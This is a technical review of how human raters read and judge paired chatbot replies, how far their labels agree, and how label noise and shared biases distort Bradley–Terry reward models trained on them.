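De Langis and colleagues paid 300 Prolific workers $3 each to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs of replies. Their dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with three raters for each pair. The requests averaged 84 words and the replies about 136. The researchers instructed raters to read the conversation and both replies carefully, and allowed them to re-read anything.

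Raters re-read the request or a reply in 54% of trials. They re-read the reply they chose in 38.4% of trials, the one they rejected in 25.4%, and the request in 26.1%. Among those who re-read anything, 74.0% ended on their chosen reply. Few people re-read in all ten trials or in none. How often they re-read was unrelated to how similar the two replies were in meaning.

Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed more often looped back and forth between the two replies. Looping happened in 17.7% of trials. De Langis and colleagues interpret re-reading as careful review and looping as indecision. That is plausible, but the pattern could be partly explained by some pairs being harder to judge. Two replies of nearly equal merit would tend to cause both looping and disagreement, even among equally careful raters.

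### Where raters stop reading

Raters often chose without finishing both replies. They rarely skipped words early in a reply but skipped more towards the end, especially in the reply they rejected. On average they skipped 21.7 words of the rejected reply and 15.6 words of the chosen one. De Langis and colleagues suspect that people soon recognise the worse reply and stop reading it.

Skimming saves time, and it does no harm if the beginning of a reply is bad enough to decide the choice. It is risky when the request contains a definite requirement, because the relevant part of the reply may come late. A lamp description, for example, might give the price in its last sentence. Raters who agreed had paused on about the same share of the words as raters who disagreed (58% and 57%), so skimming did not noticeably reduce agreement, but two raters can easily agree about a reply that neither has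 finished.

PreferRead's raters paused on an average of 55% of the words in the replies. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) found much the same with a laboratory eye tracker in *OASST-ETC Dataset*. Their 24 participants, who all had at least a master's degree, never stopped on about half of the words in the AI replies they were judging.

The two studies appear to conflict over rejected replies. PreferRead's raters read less of them, while Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that people spent longer on each word. Both could be true if readers slow down over a confusing sentence and then give up. But the second finding is weak evidence about how people read the replies they themselves reject, because the study sorted replies into "chosen" and "rejected" using the original dataset's labels. Those labels matched participants' own choices in only 58% of trials, compared with the 50% expected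 from guessing.

The differences were also small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. A computer model that predicted reading times from the text alone produced a weaker difference in the same direction, so part of the effect probably comes from the wording of the lower-ranked replies. The procedure also differed from ordinary preference rating. Participants read the request on one screen and then rated each reply on a separate screen, so they could not compare replies side by side and apparently could not return to the request.

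*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) studied conditions closer to everyday chatbot use. Its 59 crowdworkers picked topics that interested them, asked AI models their own questions and judged the answers. They read unblurred text while a webcam estimated where they were looking and the website logged their mouse movements.

Workers paid most attention to the early part of longer answers, and some barely read the answer. The researchers had already removed 24 other workers based on how much text they viewed and how well they summarised their conversations. In side-by-side comparisons, workers tended to prefer the answer they had read further into.

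Adding the mouse and gaze data raised the accuracy of predicting people's preferences from about 55% to 64%. The 64% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the comparisons they later used to test the predictions. With all the measurements, accuracy was 61%. *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that eye movements help predict how people judge pairs of AI-written passages.

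Reading behaviour can predict a rater's preference even if the rater checked nothing. Someone may finish an answer because they already like it, or finishing it may make them like it more. Chang and colleagues' participants had also just written the questions, so they had little need to reread them, whereas a hired rater sees the request for the first time.

The study also suggests that mouse movements are a poor measure of how people read short answers, where mouse position and gaze were only weakly related. The two matched much better for longer answers, where people had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll. On an ordinary page without blurring, a company that logged only mouse movements could easily miss most of how raters read a short output.

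### The last look at the chosen reply

De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters who finished reading on the reply they chose were making "a final confirmation check before submission". Maya would be making such a check if she went back to the polished lamp description to see whether it gives the price, and dropped it when she found that it doesn't. But Omar might reread his favourite line just to enjoy it, without checking anything or intending to change his mind.

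The last look may also have little to do with checking or justifying, because people tend to look at whatever they are about to choose, even when they don't have to check anything. *Gaze differences in configural and elemental evaluation during multi-attribute decision-making* reports that people chose the option they had looked at last in 72% of trials, close to PreferRead's 74.0%. *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* cites a study in which people's gaze favoured the item they picked even when they were asked to pick something they did not want.

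In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people a prompt with two AI images and asked which they preferred. People looked equally at both images until about a second before they pressed a key, when their gaze shifted towards the one they chose. By the time they pressed the key, they were looking at that image about 80% of the time. The shift was much the same whether people felt sure or unsure, although they switched between the images more often when unsure.

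One explanation is that people have already decided by then. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* presents a model in which people's gaze moves to the chosen item only after they have committed to it, but before they report the choice. If that is right, the last look can't be a check, because the choice has already been made. But looking can sometimes also influence a choice. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* describes an experiment in which making people look more often at one of two faces shifted their preferences towards that face by about 10%.

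These results don't apply directly to PreferRead, which counted a visit only if it lasted at least a second. Visits that long are more deliberate than quick eye movements, and raters were probably re-reading during some of them.

Even so, the record doesn't show which reply the rater favoured beforehand. If Maya leaned towards the polished description, found no price in it, and then re-read the plain one before choosing it, she would count as another rater who read her chosen reply last, and her successful check would look like confirmation in the data.

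The 74.0% figure is therefore poor evidence for either interpretation. The difference in how often raters returned to the chosen and rejected replies is slightly better evidence that they were looking for confirmation, since comparing two replies on a requirement usually means looking at both. But a rater who has found a serious fault in one reply has no reason to go back to it.

### Going back to the request

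Going back to the request matters more, because it contains the requirements. De Langis and colleagues write in the abstract of the version they published in May 2026 that raters "rarely revisit the prompt". But the raters returned to it in 26.1% of trials, about as often as they returned to the rejected reply.

Raters also paused on slightly more of the request's words (59%) than of the replies' words (55%). They may have given the user's own words more attention than the 59% figure indicates, because a request in this dataset can include earlier turns of the conversation, including the AI's answers. In an example about eating egg yolks, a rater spent more time on the user's questions than on the AI's long-winded earlier answer.

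Raters generally read the request, and a short one is easy to remember, but research on visual search suggests that people look back more than they need to. In *Don't hide the instruction manual* (Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues, 2023), people searched a crowded display for particular items while a picture of those items stayed available. They looked back at the picture, especially when the search was hard, and those who looked back tended to perform better. *Persistent resampling of external information despite 25 repetitions* found that people kept looking back even when the same items had come up 25 times.

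If raters behaved like this, those who were checking would often look back at even a short request. But looking back in a search task takes only an eye movement, and *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability* concludes that the habit depends on the information always being available. PreferRead's raters had to move the mouse back to the request and uncover the blurred words again. In a pilot study, seven people complained that the mouse tracking slowed them down. The blurring may well have discouraged raters from going back to the request.

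The one-second rule probably also hid some returns, because a rater can confirm that the limit is 150 words in less than a second. If raters in PreferRead had read all three parts of the page and gone back at the reported rates, they would have moved between parts at least 2.9 times per trial on average, but the reported average was 2.47. Unless de Langis and colleagues counted these moves differently, raters must have spent less than a second on at least one part of the page in many trials. Some requests were only four words long, so even a first reading could have been too quick to count.

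Eye tracking would pick up these glances. Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded when people looked at the prompt, but they don't report how often people went back to it. Participants took 11 seconds per trial on average and spent only about 4.4 of those looking at the two images. They presumably spent much of the remaining time reading the prompt for the first time, but they could have spent some of it going back to check it.

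### An experiment to separate checking from confirming

A better test would use longer requests, each with one definite requirement that is easy to forget. The shop owner might give a dozen details about the lamp and mention the price only once, in the middle. The polished description would leave out the price in half of the trials, and the plain one in the other half.

Raters would read everything once, mark the description they were leaning towards, and then reread any of it they wished before making a final choice. If they were checking, they should go back to the line about the price and abandon their early favourite more often when it lacked a price. If they wanted confirmation, they should go back to their favourite and keep it whether or not it included a price. Marking an early preference might itself make raters more committed, so another group would need to do the task without that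 step.

The researchers could also stop raters from returning to the page after the first reading in a random half of the trials. If re-reading works as a check, raters in those trials should choose descriptions without a price more often. If it only reassures them, their choices should hardly change. The test would need a requirement that raters actually forget, because a rater who remembered the price would choose correctly with or without re-reading.

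## Agreement between raters, and with oneself later

An ordinary preference dataset contains no reading records or planted errors, but its makers can still measure how reproducible the labels are. They can give the same item to several raters and measure *inter-rater agreement*, which is how often different raters give the same judgement. They can also measure *test-retest agreement*, which is how often one rater gives the same judgement when shown the item again later. Raters can agree because they all checked the request or because they all enjoy lively prose, so high agreement doesn't show that they checked, though researchers often treat it as a sign of good data.

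### Correcting for chance

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can look better than it is, because two people who toss coins to choose between two outputs agree half the time. *Chance-corrected agreement* measures how far raters get beyond that. A common version is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 63% of pairs and each picks the left-hand output half the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.13 / 0.50, or 0.26, which is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

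Chance agreement is higher when one answer is much more common than the other, as it probably was when two experts answered yes-or-no questions about single requirements. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 tasks in which people sorted texts into categories. When they looked for negative campaigning, they agreed 98.7% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters, was 0.869. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 90% agreement. In half of the 14 tasks, alpha was below 0.4, with an average of 0.28, so weak agreement is also common outside chatbot rating.

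### What 63% implies about errors

The 63% figure is the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers in the company's 2022 work on HH-RLHF. Wu infers from it that 10% to 15% of the labels are noise.

The simplest calculation gives a much higher number. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and both raters get it wrong with the same probability *e*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

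(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.63

This gives an error rate of about 24.5%. The equation's other solution is 75.5%, which people usually set aside because it would mean raters are mostly wrong. If each rater erred only 10% of the time, they would agree on 82% of pairs, and at 15%, on 74.5%.

Wu's estimate of noise could still hold if the researchers were wrong 31% to 34% of the time, much more often than the crowdworkers. That is possible, since the crowdworkers had written the conversations themselves and knew what they wanted, but it is a strong assumption.

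Two later studies compared new raters with the original HH-RLHF labels and found less agreement.

| Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | Kappa, if choices are balanced | Error rate, if equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 0.26 | 24.5% |
| PreferRead's raters and the original labels | 59% | 0.18 | 28.8% |
| Wu's raters and the original labels | 56.1% | 0.12 | 32.5% |

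The difference between the last two rows is only weak evidence that Wu's raters were worse. Wu's figure is based on about 1,000 choices, so it could easily be off by three points either way, and the two studies selected their pairs differently.

Three raters judged each pair in PreferRead, so de Langis and colleagues could also measure agreement among the new raters. Alpha was 0.25, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 62.5% when choices are balanced. This was slightly higher than the new raters' agreement with the original labels. On the assumptions above, each new rater would be wrong 25% of the time and the original labels 32% of the time.

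That second number shows where the calculation becomes unreliable. The original worker may have wanted something that a stranger reading the conversation later could not guess, in which case the later raters are wrong. On a question of taste, no rater is wrong. But if two raters tend to fall for the same fluent, wrong answer, they agree more often than independent raters would, and the formula underestimates the error rate.

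### Where disagreement comes from

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether disagreement comes from the pairs of replies themselves or from the way researchers ask about them. They had 33 students on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, with two students per pair. In one task, the students chose reply A, reply B or neither. In the other, done at a different time, the same students scored each reply separately from 1 to 5. The instructions asked about "quality" and deliberately did not define it.

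When choosing between replies, two students gave the same answer 59% of the time. Agreement in PreferRead was also 59%, but the students' figure shows stronger agreement because they had three answers to pick from (either reply or "neither"). Given how often they used each answer, they would agree about 36% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.36, twice PreferRead's 0.18. Dsouza and Kovatchev report 0.40, using a version of kappa that counts opposite choices as a bigger disagreement than one student choosing a reply and the other choosing "neither". The students picked opposite replies for 19% of the pairs.

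Raters agreed about as much overall when they scored the replies separately, but the pairs they disagreed about strongly in one task were mostly different from those in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few pairs are ambiguous no matter how raters are asked about them, and that difficulty depends more on the task's design than on the pair.

The first half of this conclusion is less secure than it looks, because only two students judged each pair. Two people can agree by luck about a difficult pair, or disagree about an easy one because one of them misread it. So the list of pairs they disagreed on would change considerably from one task to the next, even if the same pairs were always the difficult ones.

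Comparing each student with themselves gives better evidence that the format matters. A student's choice matched the preference implied by their own scores 60% of the time, barely more than the 59% for two different students. Many of the mismatches involved a tie in one of the tasks, but for 12% of the pairs, students reversed their preference between the tasks.

Agreement on the choosing task rises to 67% if the researchers drop the pairs with the largest disagreements. Dropping such pairs would raise agreement in any data, so the increase doesn't show that raters judged the remaining pairs more carefully.

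Wu cites *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) as finding that raters' preferences diverge on over 30% of examples because of systematic factors, not random noise. A calculation that treats every disagreement as random poorly describes raters who, for instance, understand "helpful" differently.

### Tasks with high agreement

Some studies report nearly perfect agreement. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.967 across all pairs, and the lowest was 0.939.

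The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a tiny model by current standards, and the questions covered factual knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Many of the questions had a right answer, and a model this weak probably gave many answers that were plainly wrong. People find it much easier to agree that a sum is wrong than to agree on which of two good chatbot replies is more helpful.

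Tiwari also reports a reliability of 0.996, but this is for the average of the nine people's scores, which is more reliable than one person's scores. If any two raters' scores correlated at only 0.5, the average of nine raters' scores would still have a reliability of about 0.90.

The same applies to *LLMAdBench* (2026), which asked people to choose between chatbot replies with advertisements placed in different ways. When the researchers repeatedly split the judgements into random halves, the overall preferences in the two halves matched closely, with a reliability of 0.966 to 0.975. Individual raters may have agreed much less. If 60% of people prefer one placement, two large halves of the data will almost always both show a majority for it, but two people picked at random will agree only 52% of the time.

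Agreement can also be fairly high when people choose between two replies. In *TaP* (2025), raters who could declare a tie agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 prompts, compared with 60% to 75% in other work. Each pair of replies came from two different models, which may have made the better one easier to spot than if both had come from the same model.

Raters also tend to agree more when what they are judging is easy to see. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated how similar two AI answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form, which includes layout and sentence construction, but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The best predictor of the form ratings was whether both answers used lists, which a reader can see without reading the text.

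### The same rater a few days later

When two people disagree, they may simply have different standards. That can't explain why one person gives different answers to the same question.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a small test of whether raters agree with their own earlier judgments. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant. Participants either chose the answer they would rather receive and said whether it was much or slightly better, or said the two were about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

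They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0%). When they had at first called one answer much better, they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). When they had called it slightly better, they did so in 17 of 29 (58.6%). The gap is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. A switch to "about the same" also counts as a change, so they reversed their preference in at most 32% of the 75 comparisons.

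These raters had advantages that hired raters lack. They had asked the questions themselves, and the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences. Even so, almost a third of their preferences had changed three days later.

Some of the disagreement between raters may come from the same instability. If all raters had identical tastes but were no more consistent than these ten people, two of them would agree only about 68% of the time, not far above 63%. The two figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a company can't assume its raters disagree because they value different things.

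In a smaller test, by contrast, raters' scores changed little when they judged the same pairs again. Each of Qiu and colleagues' eight raters saw three pairs a second time, at least 12 items after the first, with the two answers in reverse order. In 24 repeats, they gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. No score changed by more than one point.

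When scoring meaning, raters mostly repeated their own scores but agreed only weakly with each other, which suggests they applied consistent but different standards. However, they may have remembered some of the pairs, and judging similarity differs from stating a preference.

AI judges can be very consistent without being accurate. Tiwari had LLaMA-3-8B score every answer three times, and it gave 97.3% of them the same score each time, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that an AI's judgments of research papers were more reproducible than those of people who did the task twice, and warns that a model can repeat the same bias on every run.

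### Different scores for nearly the same thing

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets in which the same people rated very similar material more than once. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies. PluriHarms contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful it would be to answer a request. The researchers counted two ratings by the same person as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

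In the latest version of the paper, 19.9% of 683 comparisons in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. Neither figure measures rater error alone. In an appendix, the researchers apply the rule to a far larger set of PRISM comparisons and find about 55% inconsistent, so the result depends heavily on which comparisons they include. The PluriHarms comparisons all come from seven pairs of requests, and the researchers consider four of those pairs different enough to deserve different ratings. One of the four pairs a request about how a school records and shares grades with a request about what personal details it keeps about pupils, and a rater who scores the second 20 points higher may simply be reading carefully.

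The other three pairs make the same request in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

PRISM offers cleaner evidence from 44 cases in which a person gave different scores to the same reply to the same prompt. The scores were 35 points apart on average. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers selected these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the cases don't show how often people are inconsistent.

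Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, where the rater had no real opinion to report, 14 as constructed preferences, four as faults in the measurement and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These are judgements about what people were thinking, and they rest partly on the topic. For example, the researchers classed every inconsistent rating of a routine greeting as a non-attitude, but that follows from their premise that nobody could have a real preference about one.

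A few cases involve something a rater could have checked. One user asked for a small story about chicken and dumplings, received advice on planning a cookbook, and scored this reply 100 on one occasion and 50 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, because the rater could have seen the advice as anticipating the user's needs. But the reply is not a story, and a rater who compared it with the request would struggle to justify full marks. In another case, the reply repeated the user's message word for word, and one person scored it 47 and 1. The score of 1 shows that this person could recognise the failure, so they probably did not read the reply properly when they gave it 47.

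When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests an average of 13.2 points higher for harm than the other half. Age, politics, personality and similar traits explained little or none of the difference in consistency, so a company could not easily screen for consistency when hiring.

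The researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected if they had grouped the same person's ratings at random. A low ratio means someone rates requests on the same theme similarly. This analysis did not use repeated ratings.

Careful raters can score badly on this measure. One request about privacy asked where a bank's chief executive went to college, and another asked what personal details a school keeps about its pupils. Raters gave the first an average of 6 and the second 51, and they were surely right to rate them differently. A rater who gave 80 to anything that mentioned personal information would look more consistent. The flipped verdicts show that the result depends a good deal on whose ratings a company keeps, but they don't show that the remaining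 raters were more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the others would produce a better reward model.

### How raters can agree without checking

A small model shows why agreement is a poor guide to whether raters check. Suppose output A meets the request, while output B fails it but reads better, like the polished lamp description. A rater checks with probability *c* and then always picks A. A rater who doesn't check picks B with probability 0.8. The probability of picking A is

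*p* = *c* + 0.2(1 − *c*)

and two independent raters agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

| How often raters check | How often they pick A | How often two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 68% |
| 30% of the time | 44% | 51% |
| 60% of the time | 68% | 56% |
| 75% of the time | 80% | 68% |
| Always | 100% | 100% |

Raters who never check agree more often than raters who check 30% or 60% of the time, because they share a preference for B. A rater who starts to check will disagree with the others more often. Agreement falls to 50% when raters check 37.5% of the time, and it doesn't rise above the level for raters who never check until they check more than 75% of the time. A company that trained its raters to check more often could therefore see agreement fall while the labels improved.

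Even after correcting for chance, agreement can be higher among raters who never check than among those who sometimes do. If output A appears on the left in half the pairs, raters choose each side equally often and chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then 0.36 for raters who never check, 0.01 for those who check 30% of the time and 0.13 for those who check 60% of the time.

In this model, 63% agreement could come from raters who check about 69% of the time or from raters who check about 6% of the time. The first group picks the wrong output in 24.5% of cases and the second in 75.5%. These are the two solutions to the earlier equation for the error rate. Reporting the lower error rate assumes that raters are usually right, which can't be confirmed from the agreement figure.

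Repeating the task doesn't help either, because raters with a stable preference for B would give the same labels again. Pooling more of these labels would only make that preference look more certain.

The model covers only pairs in which the better-written output fails to meet the request. When the better-written output does meet the request, raters who check and raters who don't will mostly pick the same one, and more checking raises agreement from the start. Real datasets contain both kinds of pair, and an overall agreement figure mixes them. To separate them, someone has to establish which output meets the request before raters see the pair.

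## What unchecked labels do to a reward model

Reward model training usually gives every label the same weight, whether the rater checked the outputs, guessed, or just preferred the livelier prose. The number of wrong labels matters, but whether they err in the same direction matters more.

### How votes become rewards

The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of two outputs, it predicts that a rater will choose A with probability

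*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If the rewards are equal, each output has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 in A's favor gives it a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Conversely, if a share *P* of raters choose A, the gap that fits their votes is ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), so when 80% choose A, the gap is 1.39. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as likely as possible. Adding 5 to every reward would not change these chances, because they depend only on the gaps.

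Most pairs get only a few labels, often just one. The reward model learns from features that the chosen outputs share across thousands of pairs, such as a friendly tone or a correct price. For simplicity, the calculations below treat many similar pairs as one pair with many votes.

### Random mistakes shrink the gap

Suppose raters click the wrong button in a fraction *e* of comparisons, whatever the outputs contain. Output A then gets votes from raters who prefer it and click correctly, and from raters who prefer B and slip:

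*P*′ = (1 − *e*)*P* + *e*(1 − *P*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*P*

With *P* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.2, the share of votes for A falls to 0.68 and the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. With enough data, the reward model still ranks A above B at any flip rate below 50%, but at 50% the votes split evenly on every pair.

Big gaps shrink the most. If 99% of raters prefer A, the same 20% of flips cut the gap from 4.60 to 1.35, and no gap can exceed 1.39 however lopsided the true preference is. An excellent output therefore appears to beat a bad one by only slightly more than a fairly good output does. This is often tolerable because a reward model has to rank outputs reliably but doesn't have to predict exact probabilities, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues.

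Randomly flipped labels mainly increase the amount of data developers need. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies a method that trains a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and corrects for a known flip rate, *e*. The paper's upper limit on the error is proportional to 1/(1 − 2*e*) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. To reach the same limit as with no flips, a developer would need about 2.8 times as many labels at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. The actual increase could be smaller, since these figures come from a worst-case guarantee.

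### Mistakes that lean one way

More data doesn't help when raters tend to make the same mistake. In the earlier model of agreement, raters who checked 30% of the time chose the output that met the request in 44% of cases. The reward gap that fits their votes is ln(0.44 / 0.56), or −0.24, so the reward model learns to score the other output higher. The chance that a majority favours the right output falls from roughly one in ten with 100 votes to below one in 10,000 with 1,000 votes.

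The 44% who chose correctly also don't affect which output gets the higher reward. If two lamp descriptions differ only in the way this pair does, a developer who keeps the higher-scoring one will always keep the one without the price, even though the raters were almost evenly split.

Training the language model can strengthen the lean further. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength *λ*, for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, a reward gap between two outputs multiplies the original odds of the higher-reward one over the other by exp(gap / *λ*). Suppose the original model leaves out the price in 20% of lamp descriptions, and those descriptions have a reward advantage of 0.24. If *λ* is 0.1, the model at the optimum would leave out the price nearly three-quarters of the time.

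*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* uses the same formulas to argue that even a small bias shared by raters matters. A shift from an even split to 53% creates a reward gap of 0.12. The paper suggests that stress might cause such a shift, but it presents no data from raters. It also calculates that an average over 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200 under similar conditions could be only as reliable as one over 48 independent raters, if judgements within a group had a correlation of 0.1.

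Real reward models learn preferences for style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset that developers had used to train several public reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, human raters had preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. The researchers then had an AI model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. When that feature was the use of lists, the reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs.

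The increase from 65.5% to 89.5% is weak evidence of amplification, because people who judged the rewritten pairs liked lists about as much as the reward models did. Jargon is a better example. The training labels favoured the answer with more jargon only 54.4% of the time, but on the rewritten pairs the reward models preferred jargon much more often than people did, and contradicted the majority of human judges in over half of the cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that the reward models exaggerated a slight preference for jargon in the labels. The comparison doesn't prove this, because a reward model starts as a language model and could have acquired the preference before it was trained on any labels.

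### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu directly tested the effect of random labeling mistakes by training two reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of the 160,800 training pairs. The models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion. Wu trained each several times at every flip rate and tested them all on 8,552 other pairs, which kept the original raters' labels.

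Wu measured accuracy, which is how often a reward model scored the chosen reply above the rejected one, and the reward margin, which is the average gap between their scores. The margin fell to half its original size at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy fell much more slowly, for example in DeBERTa.

| Labels flipped | Drop in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the model without flips |
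|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Wu concludes that a developer who watches only accuracy would miss serious damage. The halved margin is weak evidence for this. Under the formula for random flips, small gaps should halve at a flip rate of 25% and larger ones at a somewhat lower rate, which is roughly what happened. Halving every reward would also leave the ranking of outputs unchanged. In training, it would act like doubling the penalty for moving away from the original model, and a developer could compensate by lowering that penalty.

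More worryingly, at a 10% flip rate, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently, although its accuracy barely moved. This would be consistent with about 6.1% of pairs going from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs, but they show that two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can disagree about many individual outputs.

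The drop in accuracy from flipping 30% of the labels is also larger than it looks, because it removed about a quarter of DeBERTa's advantage over guessing. Flipping half the labels lowered its accuracy by 17.4 points, to about chance, so its original accuracy can't have been much more than 67%.

Other researchers have found that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well training with it will work. *R-Align* (2026) describes two AI judges with similar scores on standard tests of reward models. A language model trained with one judge kept improving, while a model trained with the other became much worse even though its reward kept rising. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do little harm and a few may help.

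DeBERTa's scores also became more closely tied to length as the labels got worse. The correlation between a reply's length and its reward rose from 0.16 without flips to 0.29 at a 30% flip rate. At 50%, the rewards were all close together, but their order still correlated with length at 0.39. Labels flipped at that rate contain no information, so the preference for longer replies probably came from the model or the training process. Random mistakes by raters can apparently leave a reward model with a consistent bias that the raters did not have.

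### Close pairs and clear pairs

Wu also ran two tests that used reward margin to choose which 30% of the labels to flip. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while flipping those with the largest margins left it largely intact. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently after the first change and 23% after the second.

Wu considers this especially important because of a separate experiment with AI judges. The judges were more likely to accept a false claim that they had chosen the reply they rejected if their initial preference was weak. Wu reports no such result for the human raters, and there are two other problems with applying the finding to them. A missed swap in the choice blindness experiment did not produce a wrong label. And if raters could not tell which of two close replies was better, they would choose the wrong one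 about half the time, whereas Wu flipped every label in the group. That systematic error teaches the reward model the reverse of the original judgements, which makes it a much harsher test than guessing.

It is also unclear why reversing the clear pairs did so little harm, since they should train the model strongly in the wrong direction. Wu doesn't explain how the margins used to sort the pairs were calculated, which makes the result hard to interpret. An earlier study, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), found almost the opposite: its reward model improved when it reversed the 20% of pairs with the lowest estimated preference strength. Many of those pairs were probably mislabeled, so reversing them corrected more mistakes than it introduced. The closest pairs in Wu's experiment may have been different, but the conflict is a good reason not to treat Wu's result as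 a general rule.

### Picking the best of 64 replies

Wu used *best-of-N selection* to test whether flipped labels lead to worse outputs. A language model writes *N* replies to the same request, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This can substitute for full training because it also favours high-reward outputs, and it takes less computation because it doesn't change the language model.

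Wu had a small Gemma model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the reply it scored highest from groups of 1 to 64, and a separate "gold" scorer rated the selected replies. The reward model trained without flips improved the gold score by 0.335 over taking a single reply. The improvement shrank as the flip rate rose, reaching effectively zero at 50%.

The expected result at 50% is zero, because those labels are random. Wu also observes that every reward model's scores rose as *N* grew, even those of the model trained on random labels. This would happen with any scorer, since the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two. Developers therefore can't use a rising reward as evidence that outputs are getting better.

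The gold scorer was the reward model trained on HH-RLHF without flips, so it measures how far the flips moved the other reward models from the original labels, not whether those labels were right. If HH-RLHF's raters often chose fluent replies that ignored part of the request, the gold scorer would have learned to favor such replies, and would give a high score to a lamp description that left out the price. The accuracy test has the same limitation, because its answer key is the raters' choices.

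The original labels also contained mistakes. If 24.5% of them were wrong, as the simplest reading of the 63% agreement rate implies, then flipping 10% of the labels at random would raise the total to only 29.6%, because some flips would correct labels that were already wrong. Wu chose the flip rates, which add to the existing errors, so they don't estimate how often raters make mistakes.

### How well reward models tolerate noise

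Other experiments with random flips are more reassuring. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public datasets and used models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, which are old and small by current standards. They concluded that performance held up until they flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. With 30% flipped, the reward models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of their best accuracy.

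These percentages can be misleading because a reward model that guesses will be right half the time. The lowest figure, 78.9%, was for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. If its best accuracy was 65%, for example, keeping 78.9% of that would leave it at about 51%, barely better than guessing. Keeping 95% would leave it at about 62%.

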